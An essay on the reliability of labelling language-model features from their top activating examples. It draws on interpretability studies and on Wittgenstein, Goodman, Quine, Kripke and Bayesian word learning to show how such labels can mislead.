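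How can a label with such a high score do so badly? Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the inputs that the label covers don't activate the neuron. In the simulation test, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the test can detect the error only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share *q* of all excerpts does, the probability of this is

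$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If a year appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the chance is about half a per cent, so the label would get a perfect score more than 99 times out of 100.

Near misses, texts that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, work well for catching labels that are too broad. A sentence containing "2001" would expose the bad label. Near misses would probably improve the "references to coffee" label too, because a sentence about espresso should leave the "coff" feature inactive, and the labeler could then narrow the label to the word "coffee". But they would not show that the feature also responds to sentences about coffins, because those sentences activate it and so are not near misses. Finding the coffin sentences requires searching a large corpus for everything that activates the feature, as Huang and colleagues did, or guessing that spelling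 matters.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labeled neurons affect the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran this kind of test on two tasks for each of several concepts, including unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. For each concept, they used groups of neurons whose labels mentioned it. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen groups of the same size. Neurons for numbers had somewhat more effect.

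Poor labels explain part of this result, since neurons the researchers selected by comparing activations with the relevant tokens had much larger effects. But no single neuron they tried could change the model's behaviour on any of the tasks, and even the better groups contained hundreds of neurons. So an accurate label for a single neuron might be of little use for controlling the model.

Later results on autoencoder features look better. Tian and colleagues found that only about one well-labeled feature in 16 fired on half or fewer of the texts it should have matched. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Tian and colleagues tested features against examples instead of labels and had removed the difficult ones first. Huang and colleagues also warn against extending their results to models with other architectures.

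### Other datasets and weaker activations

A researcher could confidently give the same neuron completely different labels depending on which dataset they used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took 768 numbers from the model's last layer, one per neuron, and then looked for the sentences that most activated each neuron. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported events such as a battle or a record deal. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

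To find out how general this was, the researchers annotated lists of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing whether a list held a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80 per cent of the neurons, compared with 14 per cent for the random lists. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Both annotators also saw a pattern 82 per cent of the time when the top sentences were for a random direction, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special.

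Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how sentences are arranged in BERT's 768-dimensional space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near one another and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier can tell the four apart, and the furthest sentences in one region need not resemble those in another. The annotators' tendency to see patterns also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

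Some directions did behave consistently. The researchers checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. This was true of roughly a quarter of all pairs of neurons and words within a single dataset, and of 1.9 per cent in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

They advise researchers to use several datasets, and later work has partly done so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers (2024)* studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The strongest prompts for each neuron came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a shared pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

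Autoencoder features are probably less vulnerable than BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so any dataset will yield ten top sentences, whether or not they are related to what the neuron does elsewhere. A sparse feature is zero on most tokens and may not fire at all in a dataset with nothing relevant. This protects against false patterns, but the top examples can still show only part of what a feature responds to. In a dataset of restaurant reviews, the "coff" feature would always look like a coffee feature.

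Even within one dataset, a neuron's strongest activations can be a poor guide to the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set the activation of each neuron in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 test images. They then added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most strongly.

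| Images with the highest activations | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2 per cent | 10% |
| Top 10 per cent | 31% |
| Top 50 per cent | 77% |

A well-known earlier labeling method used a neuron's top 15 images. Each matters eight or nine times as much as an average image, so there is some reason to look at them first. But they are so few that together they account for almost none of what the neuron does. Researchers can even alter a vision network so that a neuron's top images change but the network's behaviour barely does.

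Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs that activate a neuron weakly often show different things from those that activate it strongly, so the strongest examples can miss part of what it responds to. One neuron in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of birds at different levels.

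One method replaces the single label with a weighted list of concepts. If a neuron's label is "2 × dog + 1 × pet", its predicted activation on an image is twice the probability that the image shows a dog plus the probability that it shows a pet. The method chooses the concepts and weights to fit the neuron's activations on all the images, including the weak ones. In one of its developers' tests, these lists scored more than three times as high as earlier labels.

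Sampling from every band of activation is a simpler version of the same idea, and it would reveal the dogs as well as the snowmobiles. But people find the wider range of activations harder to understand, and some labels become too vague, as Paulo and colleagues found. Sampling this way also doesn't help with a feature that has low sensitivity, because the feature fires on every excerpt in the sample.

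### Good scores from an untrained network

A label that passes all these checks may still describe something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders in the usual way, but on language models with random weights. These models predict text very poorly, so a feature that an autoencoder finds in one of them can't be something the model learned.

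The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the model's weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token into its first list of numbers. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

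The researchers used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to label 100 features from each autoencoder, then measured its performance on the fuzzing test, which uses marked tokens, as an AUC. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at the layers they tested, while the control stayed near chance. The overlap was smaller for small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model.

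A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it processes the same token the same way each time. If "coffee" always enters as the same list of numbers, some trace of that list remains after the random layers, and an autoencoder can find it. The control removes this regularity, which is why its scores fall sharply.

The examples that Heap and colleagues print show this. One feature from a random network fires on the token "Pul" in "Pulitzer" and "Pulverizer", and its label mentions the Pulitzer prize for journalism. It resembles the "coff" feature in Llama, although this network has learned nothing about prizes or spelling. Another feature fires on the word "tasks" in all three of its printed examples. Its label, "nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", with some further qualifications, describes a broader concept than those examples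 support.

More datasets, weaker activations and near misses would help correct that label to something like "the word *tasks*". The corrected label would be accurate but still not evidence of learning. Only a comparison with a random network can address this, and Heap and colleagues recommend making one routinely.

They are careful about how far the result goes. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, only that high average scores don't necessarily show that they have. Their own data contain a difference that the averages hide. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples:

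$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. If the feature fires only on "tasks", *H* is 0, and if its activation is spread equally over four tokens, *H* is 2. In the trained models, *H* rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tended to stay lower. In the random versions of the largest model, the features with good scores were mostly those that fired on one or a few tokens. The trained version also had such features, but some of its others fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

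## Wittgenstein's argument that nothing inner fixes what pointing means

Someone who labels a feature from its strongest examples has to work out what they are examples of. A child has a similar task when a parent points at a ball and says "That is red". This is an ostensive definition, which explains a word by pointing at an example. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) argued that nothing going on inside the person who points is enough by itself to make the gesture mean one thing rather than another.

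The main part of the book consists of 693 short numbered remarks, and Wittgenstein doesn't set the argument out in steps. Arranged as premises, it runs as follows:

1. A pointing gesture fits many different things that someone could mean by it.
2. The same inner accompaniment, such as a feeling or an effort of attention, can go with different meanings, and different accompaniments can go with the same meaning.
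3. People can apply an image or a formula in the mind in more than one way. If a further image or formula has to say which way is right, the same problem arises for that one, and so on without end.
4. What settles the meaning is the surroundings: people's training, what came before and after the gesture, and the use they then make of the word.

So if we knew everything that went on in someone's mind as she pointed, but nothing else, we could not tell what she meant.

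### What a gesture leaves open

In §28, Wittgenstein imagines someone defining the number two by pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". A listener who doesn't know the word might think it names this group of nuts. If the speaker instead wants to name the group, the listener might take the name for a numeral. If the speaker points to a person and says their name, the listener might even take it for the word for a colour or a point of the compass.

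The speaker can prevent some of these mistakes by saying "This number is called 'two'" (§29). But that helps only a listener who understands the word "number", and an explanation of "number" will use other words she must also understand. Pointing works well when the listener already knows what role the word has in the language. If she knows that "sepia" will name a colour, "That is called 'sepia'" may be enough (§30). Similarly, "This is the king" teaches someone how to use a chess piece only if he already knows the rest of the game, or at least what a piece in a game is (§31).

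Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, reads these remarks as a criticism of Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus*, in which names are the foundation of meaningful language. If people need some ability to use language before they can name things, naming can't be the foundation of that ability.

Wittgenstein claims only that the gesture and the object in an ostensive definition don't exclude other readings. This doesn't make the definition defective. He calls defining "two" by pointing to two nuts perfectly exact, and he notes that people can misunderstand any definition.

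### Pointing to a shape and pointing to a colour

A natural reply is that the listener doesn't need to know any language and only has to guess what the speaker is pointing to, such as the object's shape or colour. In §33 Wittgenstein asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. People will say that they meant something different each time, though the finger may have done the same thing. If he asks how they did it, they will say that they concentrated on the colour or the shape.

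People do many different things when they attend to a colour. They may compare two blues, mix paint to match the sky, or look for a blue book. Sometimes they cover an object's outline with a hand, or stare at the object and try to remember where they saw its colour before. Wittgenstein accepts that such things happen, but denies that any of them is what makes us say that someone is attending to the colour.

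In §34 Wittgenstein imagines a man who always follows the outline with his eyes and has a certain feeling when he attends to a shape. The man does both while pointing to a circular object and saying "That is called a 'circle'". A listener could see his eyes move, feel everything he feels, and still understand the word differently. The difference might show only later, when someone asks her to point to a circle. If the object were a red plate, a detail not in Wittgenstein's example, she might point to a red square.

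The remarks in §33 and §34 support different conclusions. The variety of things people do when they attend to colour, described in §33, shows that meaning the colour isn't one particular kind of experience. It doesn't show that experience fails to fix meaning, since several different experiences could each be enough to fix the same meaning. To show that, Wittgenstein needs cases like the one in §34, where two people share an experience but understand the word differently. The case is imaginary, and it is convincing only if the description of the shared experience leaves nothing out.

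Wittgenstein also argues that even a perfect correlation between an inner event and a meaning would not show that the event is the meaning. He imagines that a particular tickle accompanied every one of his intentions, and asks what would entitle him to call the tickle the intention (§646). Similarly, he says in Part II that even if someone could do a thing only while he had a certain feeling, the feeling would not be the ability (p. 181).

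In §36, Wittgenstein argues that because people can't find any bodily action that always counts as pointing to the shape, they assume there must be a mental action instead.

### The picture of a cube

Wittgenstein argues that a mental picture doesn't fix how a word is used either, even though a picture, unlike a feeling, resembles something. In §139 he supposes that a drawing of a cube comes to mind when someone hears the word "cube". If the person then points to a triangular prism and calls it a cube, this use seems not to fit the picture, but Wittgenstein replies that it is easy to imagine a method of projection on which it does. He doesn't specify one, but one example is to represent every solid by drawing the smallest box that would hold it. A cube fills its box, so its drawing looks the same as usual. A triangular prism as wide and as tall as it is long would have the same drawing.

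Wittgenstein next considers whether the method of projection might come to mind along with the picture (§141). The person might see a diagram of two cubes with lines joining their corners. But a diagram is another picture, and someone could apply it in an unusual way too. A second diagram showing how to use the first would have the same problem, so adding more diagrams never settles that the drawing fits only cubes.

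Formulas are no better. In §151 one person writes the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and another tries to find the rule. He might think of the formula

$$a_n = n^2 + n - 1$$

or he might notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he might simply carry on writing. In any of these cases he may have understood the series. But the formula could also occur to someone who didn't understand it (§152). And people can use the same string of symbols in two ways. Wittgenstein invents the sign "x!2" and asks how someone means *x*² by it and not 2*x* (§190). The two readings give the same answer when *x* is 2 and different answers, 9 and 6, when *x* is 3. The criterion he gives is the way people have learned to use the sign and always do use it.

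Wittgenstein says in §198 that an interpretation hangs in the air along with whatever it interprets, so interpretations alone can't determine meaning. He uses the regress to reject the idea that understanding consists of adding one interpretation to another. In §201 he concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people show it in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. Saul Kripke later built a sceptical argument on these passages, but Wittgenstein doesn't conclude that no use of a picture or a rule is ever correct.

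### Meaning one person and not another

In the last thirty or so numbered remarks, Wittgenstein turns from words for shapes to what a speaker means on a particular occasion. Someone in pain who can hear a piano tuner next door says "It'll soon stop" (§666). Whether she means the pain or the tuning makes a real difference, and Wittgenstein grants that in many cases her attention will be on the one she means. But someone who is pretending to be in pain can say "It'll get better soon" and mean the pain, although he has no pain to attend to (§667). People also don't say that they didn't really mean their pain because they weren't paying enough attention to it (§674).

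Resemblance doesn't determine what a picture is of either. In §683 Wittgenstein draws a head meant to be N., and someone objects that it looks more like M. It is still a drawing of N. He makes the same point about mental images in Part II: likeness isn't what makes an image of someone an image of him (p. 177). In an invented case, Maria pictures a friend whose identical twin she has never met or heard of. Her image resembles both twins equally, but it is an image of her friend because of facts outside the image, including the years they have known each other.

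Wittgenstein's best-known remark on the subject is in Part II, on page 217. Two people say that a certain word made them both think of the same man. Wittgenstein supposes that each silently said the same words to himself, but he objects that even those words could express a thought about that man only if they belonged to a language and a context. He adds that if God had looked into their minds, "he would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of".

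The important word in this sentence is "there". God could know whom they meant from their lives, their language and the rest of the conversation. Wittgenstein denies only that God could find the answer in what was going on in their minds at that moment. Maria's case supports Wittgenstein, because a perfect view of her image would not show which twin she was thinking of.

In their 2009 edition of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, Peter Hacker and Joachim Schulte print this material as a separate fragment, no longer as Part II of the book. They regard it as work in progress that Wittgenstein would probably have changed a good deal. But the argument depends little on that one sentence, because he makes a similar point in the finished text. In §689 he agrees that there is a connection between a speaker and N., the person she is talking about, and denies only that a mental mechanism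 provides it.

### The surroundings

Wittgenstein says a pointing gesture gets its meaning from what happened before and after it (§35). A signpost gets its meaning from people's custom of going by signposts (§198). For chess, he cites the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it (§197). His simplest comparison is a brake lever, which is a brake lever only because of the rest of the mechanism and isn't even a lever once someone has taken it off its support (§6).

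The surroundings also include what the person would have said. If someone who drew a head says that it represents N., this is true partly because she would have said so if asked at the time (§684). Her later answer also counts for a great deal. If we want to know whom a speaker meant, Wittgenstein advises us to ask the speaker (p. 177), but he doesn't think the speaker finds the answer by observing himself.

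People can therefore mean things that never crossed their minds. A teacher who explains how to continue a series can truthfully say that she meant the pupil to write a certain number at the hundredth place, even if she never thought of that place (§§692–693). She can say this because she has mastered the arithmetic and taught the series in the usual way.

Wittgenstein accepts that inner events occur and can matter. He allows that there are characteristic experiences of pointing to a shape, which occur often but not always (§35), and that an image may help someone respond to a word (§6). He says experience shows that thinking of a formula is often connected with being able to continue a series (§179). He also allows for an inner state that explains what people can do. He writes that someone who calls knowing the alphabet a state of mind is thinking of a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain,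 that explains how the knowledge shows itself (§149). But then there ought to be two ways of identifying that state, one by what the apparatus does and one by how it is built.

### Intentions, experiences and a language of thought

Critics of the argument usually attack the regress or the claim that people can share an experience and mean different things. They generally accept that a gesture is ambiguous, but deny that everything in the mind is ambiguous in the same way.

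John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), holds that beliefs and intentions represent things by their own nature. A drawing represents a cube only because people use it in a certain way, but an intention to go home at five determines what would fulfil it without anyone having to use it. If Searle is right, the man who defines "circle" can settle what the word means by intending it to apply to circular things. The regress never starts, because an intention doesn't have to be interpreted as a picture does. Searle adds that an intention has its content only together with many other mental states and against a background of skills and habits. He places these within the person, while Wittgenstein also includes customs.

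John McDowell reaches a related conclusion but presents it as Wittgenstein's own. In "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984) and later papers, he argues that the regress depends on assuming that whatever comes to mind stands there, like a signpost, until someone interprets it. He takes §201 to reject this assumption. On his view, someone who has grown up with a practice can understand an instruction without interpreting it, though nobody could have this understanding without the practice, and what she understands determines what she ought to do next.

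These replies limit the argument. The claim that an inner item can be applied in several ways is convincing for images, formulas, feelings and brain states, which someone can identify without knowing what they mean. It is much less convincing for an intention to name the shape, because that description already includes what the intention is about. Wittgenstein could answer that calling something an intention with a certain content only names what he wanted explained. McDowell would reply that it needs no such explanation. This dispute matters less for features, because a researcher identifies a feature by its direction and activation, without mentioning content. The claim is therefore as convincing for features as it is for images and formulas.

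Another objection is that conscious experience itself fixes content, a view known as phenomenal intentionality, which Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended in a 2002 paper. They hold that thinking has a felt character beyond any accompanying images or bodily feelings. Two people who shared everything they felt would then share a thought, and the listener in §34 could not take the word differently while having exactly the same experience as the speaker. Wittgenstein would say that when he looks for the experience of intending something, it seems to vanish, and he finds only thoughts, feelings, movements and connections with earlier situations (§645). Neither side can easily settle this by introspection. But Horgan and Tienson accept that experience alone doesn't fix every kind of content, and that which individual a thought is about can depend on the thinker's environment. They could therefore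 agree with Wittgenstein about Maria and the twins.

Jerry Fodor's objection in *The Language of Thought* (1975) is the most relevant to neural networks. In §32 Wittgenstein criticizes Saint Augustine for describing a child who learns to speak as if it had come to a strange country and already had a language, only not this one. Fodor thinks Augustine was right. He argues that children are born with an inner system of symbols in which they think, and that they learn a word by forming and testing hypotheses about it in that system.

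Fodor explains how a child understands the inner symbols by comparing the mind with a computer. A program in an ordinary programming language has to be translated into the machine's own code, but that code needs no further translation, because the machine is built so that each instruction has the right effect. This stops the regress, since nothing has to interpret the symbols. But it explains only what happens to a symbol, not what makes it stand for circles. To explain that, Fodor's later work relies on causal relations between symbols and things in the world. So he too looks beyond the symbol itself, though he appeals to causes where Wittgenstein appeals to customs.

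In §205, Wittgenstein considers an objection to the importance of custom, which is that two people could apparently start a game of chess in a world where nobody has ever played a game. He replies by asking how the rules that define chess are present in the mind of someone who intends to play it. This casts doubt on the idea that a momentary act of intending contains all the rules. It doesn't prove that other people are necessary, since a person's own past habits might be enough. He takes up that question in his remarks about a private diary.

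### The person who reads the examples as a learner

The argument applies to neural networks in two ways. The first compares the person who labels a feature with someone learning a word from an ostensive definition. The top activating examples correspond to the objects the teacher points to, and the markers around the active tokens correspond to the finger. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a labeling model as generating hypotheses about what the feature represents. Such a model is in much the same position as Wittgenstein's traveller in §32, who has to guess what the inhabitants' definitions mean and sometimes guesses wrong.

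The examples are ambiguous in the same way as the gesture. If the marked word is "coffee", the feature may be responding to the drink, the first four letters, or the kind of sentence in which the word appears. Labeling prompts are meant to narrow the possibilities. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) includes a prompt telling GPT-5 mini that it may have to look at the words around the active tokens to see why a feature fires, and that features should have a clear, singular explanation. Like the word "number" in "This number is called 'two'", these instructions indicate what sort of answer to look for. But unlike the teacher, who knows that "number" is the right category, a researcher who asks for a single explanation is assuming that the feature has one.

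In §34, Wittgenstein judges what a listener has understood by what she points to when someone asks for a circle. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes a similar test, with prompts that have a model use a feature's label to write one sentence that should activate the feature and another that should not. But the second prompt asks for a sentence on a completely unrelated topic, which rules out near misses. If a pupil has been shown a red circle to teach him "circle", a blue square is a poor check of whether he takes the word to mean the shape or the colour, because it is neither circular nor red. A red square or a blue plate would be a better test because each has only one of the two properties.

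A feature, however, doesn't point at anything. The man with the red plate meant the shape, so a listener who takes "circle" as a colour word has misunderstood him, and he can correct her. Nobody means anything by a feature's top activating examples, which a program selects by sorting texts by their activation. The labeler's guess can still be a good or bad prediction of the feature's activations, but it can't be right or wrong about what someone meant.

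The labeler also can't rely on shared human reactions. In §185 Wittgenstein imagines a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist. Real pupils almost never do this, which is one reason pointing usually works. Someone who sees "coffee" and "coffee shop" in a list will expect "espresso" to belong with them, but the Llama feature that Ronge and colleagues studied groups them with "coffin". Networks learn from human-written text, so human expectations will often be correct, but the labeler has no general reason to trust them in a new case.

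The labeler, however, can test odd sentences that no teacher would think of, though no such test can separate two descriptions that apply to exactly the same inputs. It is therefore sensible to treat labels as reading aids rather than definitive names. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how language models use tools, does this with the labels in its tables, which it derives from top activating examples.

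Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, makes a different comparison, in which the network itself is the learner. He discusses an image classifier that learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so "wolf" could just as well have been a word for snow. He compares this to W. V. O. Quine's linguist, who hears an unknown word in the presence of a rabbit. The classifier's training is an ostensive definition, and the comparison concerns how the network came to use a word. A correct account of that would still not label any particular feature inside the classifier.

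### The activation as an inner process

The other way to apply the argument is to substitute the feature's activation for the feeling or mental picture. People who ask what a feature means often expect to find the answer in the feature, much as they expect to find a gesture's meaning in the mind of the person who points.

Like the cube drawing, an activation doesn't determine its own use. Two networks could compute the same activation on every possible input and use it differently. In one, a high value might make the word "coffee" more likely, while in the other, later layers might multiply it by zero. Different features can also serve similar functions, since two autoencoders can both reconstruct a layer well with largely different dictionaries.

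*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) includes an example that suggests how far a feature's causes and effects can differ. One feature in a Gemma model was labeled "References to political events and milestones" based on the texts that activate it most. A label based on the words the feature promotes in the output was about days, weeks, weekends and months. The two labels may be related, because reports of political events often include dates. But someone who knew only the feature's activation on a certain token could not tell which label was better.

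The comparison fails because researchers can find out more about a feature than its activations. They can record the inputs that cause an activation, trace the weights that lead out of it and change its value. They can also examine the rest of the network and the data it learned from, which are at least the kind of surroundings that a brake lever needs. Seeing the activation itself would not be enough. Wittgenstein says that it is quite inessential whether the picture of the cube is in someone's imagination or on paper in front of him (§141), and a perfect record of activations would be like God's view into the speakers' minds.

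*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives a small example. The researchers looked for features whose activations correlated with particular categories of properties, and report that most of those they found have no obvious meaning. They then steered two of them, one for "sensory" properties and one for "internal" ones, by fixing each activation at twice its typical value on the noun that activated it most. Each time, many more of the properties the model generated belonged to the matching category, while the other categories declined or hardly changed. A list of activating nouns could not have provided this evidence of what the model uses the features for.

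A network also has no inner reader, so the regress doesn't arise inside it. Later layers don't need a rule for interpreting an activation, because they just multiply it by their weights, as Fodor's computer carries out its code. A person who wants to say in words what the activation represents does have to interpret it, and she can't settle the interpretation by asking the network. A speaker can normally settle whom she meant by saying so, but a language model's description of one of its features has to be checked against the feature.

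Wittgenstein distinguishes between causing a response and making it correct. By that distinction, even the complete set of weights, which determines what the network will do on any input, would not settle which responses are correct. In §198 he considers the suggestion that a signpost is connected with people's actions because they have been trained to react to it in a certain way, and answers that this gives only a causal connection. People go by signposts only where there is a regular use of them, and a walker who reacts to one by turning the wrong way has made a mistake, even if someone can explain what caused the turn. Steering a feature shows what its activation causes, but to say that the feature fired by mistake on "coffin", a researcher would need some standard besides its causes and effects on that occasion.

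## Rival labels that fit the same examples

No finite list of examples fits only one label. If a feature's top activating examples all contain the word "coffee", the label "the word 'coffee'" fits them, but so does "the word 'coffee', and also one particular sentence about gardening", provided that sentence isn't on the list. Each untested text can be used to make another rival label in the same way. A sensible labeler would ignore most of these rivals as silly, but might also have ignored "words containing 'coff'", which described one feature of Llama 3.1 8B better than "references to coffee" did.

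### Grue, gavagai and quus

Philosophers have three famous examples of such rivals. They often discuss them together, although the examples raise different problems.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) poses a puzzle about prediction. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses a shorter version, in which a grue object is green before *t* and blue afterwards.) If *t* is the start of 2100, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after *t*. Goodman asked what justifies predicting that those emeralds will be green.

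"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman pointed out that this depends on the words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so our word would seem artificial to them.

Features have grue-like labels too. Neuronpedia's excerpts for the Wittgenstein feature are 128 tokens long. On a dashboard with excerpts of that length, the label "the word 'coffee' in the first 128 tokens of a text, and the word 'tea' after that" fits every example that the label "the word 'coffee'" fits.

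In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to undetached parts of rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a stage and some parts, so the speaker would agree to "gavagai" in the same situations under all three readings. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "the same", and she can adjust that translation to keep any of the three readings. Williams (2008) explains in *Gavagai again* that Quine's claim is about whole schemes of translation, which can differ in this way while hardly changing which sentences count as true. Quine concluded that the linguist isn't missing any evidence. According to Understanding Society's *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013),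 he held that questions about sameness of meaning have no answer beyond what people's dispositions to speak would settle.

Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about whether there is any fact about what a person meant. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his definition of a rival to addition, called *quus*:

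$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both functions. She now calculates that 68 + 57 is 125, but a sceptic replies that she always meant quus by "plus" and should therefore say 5. He lets her cite any fact about her past behaviour or mental life, and argues that none makes it true that she meant addition. He doesn't question her arithmetic or her memory. Kripke presents this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, doesn't endorse it.

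Looking at new emeralds after *t* would settle Goodman's case. More evidence would not settle Quine's, because the rival translations predict the same behaviour. In Kripke's case the rival interpretations predict different answers, but if the speaker says 125, the sceptic can still maintain that she meant quus and made a mistake.

Rival labels for features are mostly of Goodman's kind. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies Quine's example to a network that was trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars and seemed to have also learned the concept of an airplane. Räz suggests that where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. But a researcher could test the network on a picture of a shiny tube that isn't a plane. A rival of Quine's kind would have to be something like "undetached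 airplane parts", which are present in exactly the same pictures as airplanes.

### How much twenty examples can show

Children learn words from a few examples despite all these possibilities. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, consider a child who hears an adult call a Dalmatian a "dog". The word could apply to all Dalmatians, to all animals, to all dogs except Labradors, or to things that are dogs if first seen before next Monday and cats otherwise. In their theory, the child gives each candidate a probability rather than simply keeping or rejecting it. Tenenbaum and Xu (2000) presented an earlier form of the theory in a paper also titled *Word learning as Bayesian inference*.

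That probability depends partly on how plausible the candidate was beforehand and partly on the size principle. Suppose that *n* examples come at random from the things to which a word applies. If candidate *h* is the right one and covers |*h*| things, the probability of getting those particular examples is

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{\,n}}$$

provided that *h* covers all of them, and zero if it doesn't. A candidate that covers fewer things therefore gains more from each example that fits.

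The same calculation works for labels. The figures below are invented, and each word counts as one token. All twenty examples contain the word "coffee", so they fit all three labels.

| Label | Tokens covered per 10,000 | Odds for "the word 'coffee'" against this label |
|---|---|---|
| The word "coffee" | 1.0 | |
| Words beginning with "coff" | 1.1 | 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 to 1 |
| Words for drinks | 10 | 10²⁰ to 1 |

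If the feature responded equally to all drinks, twenty random examples would almost certainly include tea or beer. But "coffee" makes up most of the words that begin with "coff", so a feature for those letters would produce twenty coffee examples in a row about 15 per cent of the time. Even forty in a row would favor the coffee label over the spelling label by only about 45 to 1. These odds assume that all three labels were equally plausible beforehand. Someone who initially thought a spelling feature seven times as likely as a coffee feature would still slightly favor spelling after twenty examples. The size principle cannot distinguish the coffee label from the grue-like label about the first 128 tokens, because both cover exactly the same tokens on the dashboard.

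All of this depends on random sampling, which *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* describes as a strong assumption. People seem to be sensitive to how the examples were chosen. In Xu and Tenenbaum's *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning* (2007), learners restricted a new word to the objects most like the examples when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the examples, but not when the learners had chosen them themselves.

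The calculation doesn't apply to top activating examples, because a program selects them by strength. Suppose a feature responds to all words for drinks but most strongly to "coffee". Its twenty strongest examples will all contain "coffee", and so will its two hundred strongest if the dataset has that many. The labeler therefore has to estimate how likely a drinks feature is to be strongest on "coffee". If the chance were one in ten, another invented figure, the odds against "words for drinks" would be only 10 to 1 instead of 10²⁰ to 1, and further examples from the top would not change them. If half of all "coff" features were strongest on "coffee", the odds against the "coff" label would be 2 to 1.

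A labeler could make the calculation valid by drawing examples at random from all the tokens on which the feature is active. Even then, the number of tokens each label covers would depend on the dataset. In restaurant reviews, "coffee" and "coff" would cover nearly the same tokens, so the odds between them would stay close to even.

### Dog, greyhound or animal

A Dalmatian is also a dog, a mammal and an animal. A noun could plausibly name any of these four categories, so a learner who hears a new word for a Dalmatian has to decide how specific the word is. Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw one Dalmatian with the made-up name "fep" applied the name to all kinds of dogs, while people who saw three applied it only to Dalmatians. The size principle explains the difference, since if "fep" meant any dog, three random examples would probably not all be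 Dalmatians.

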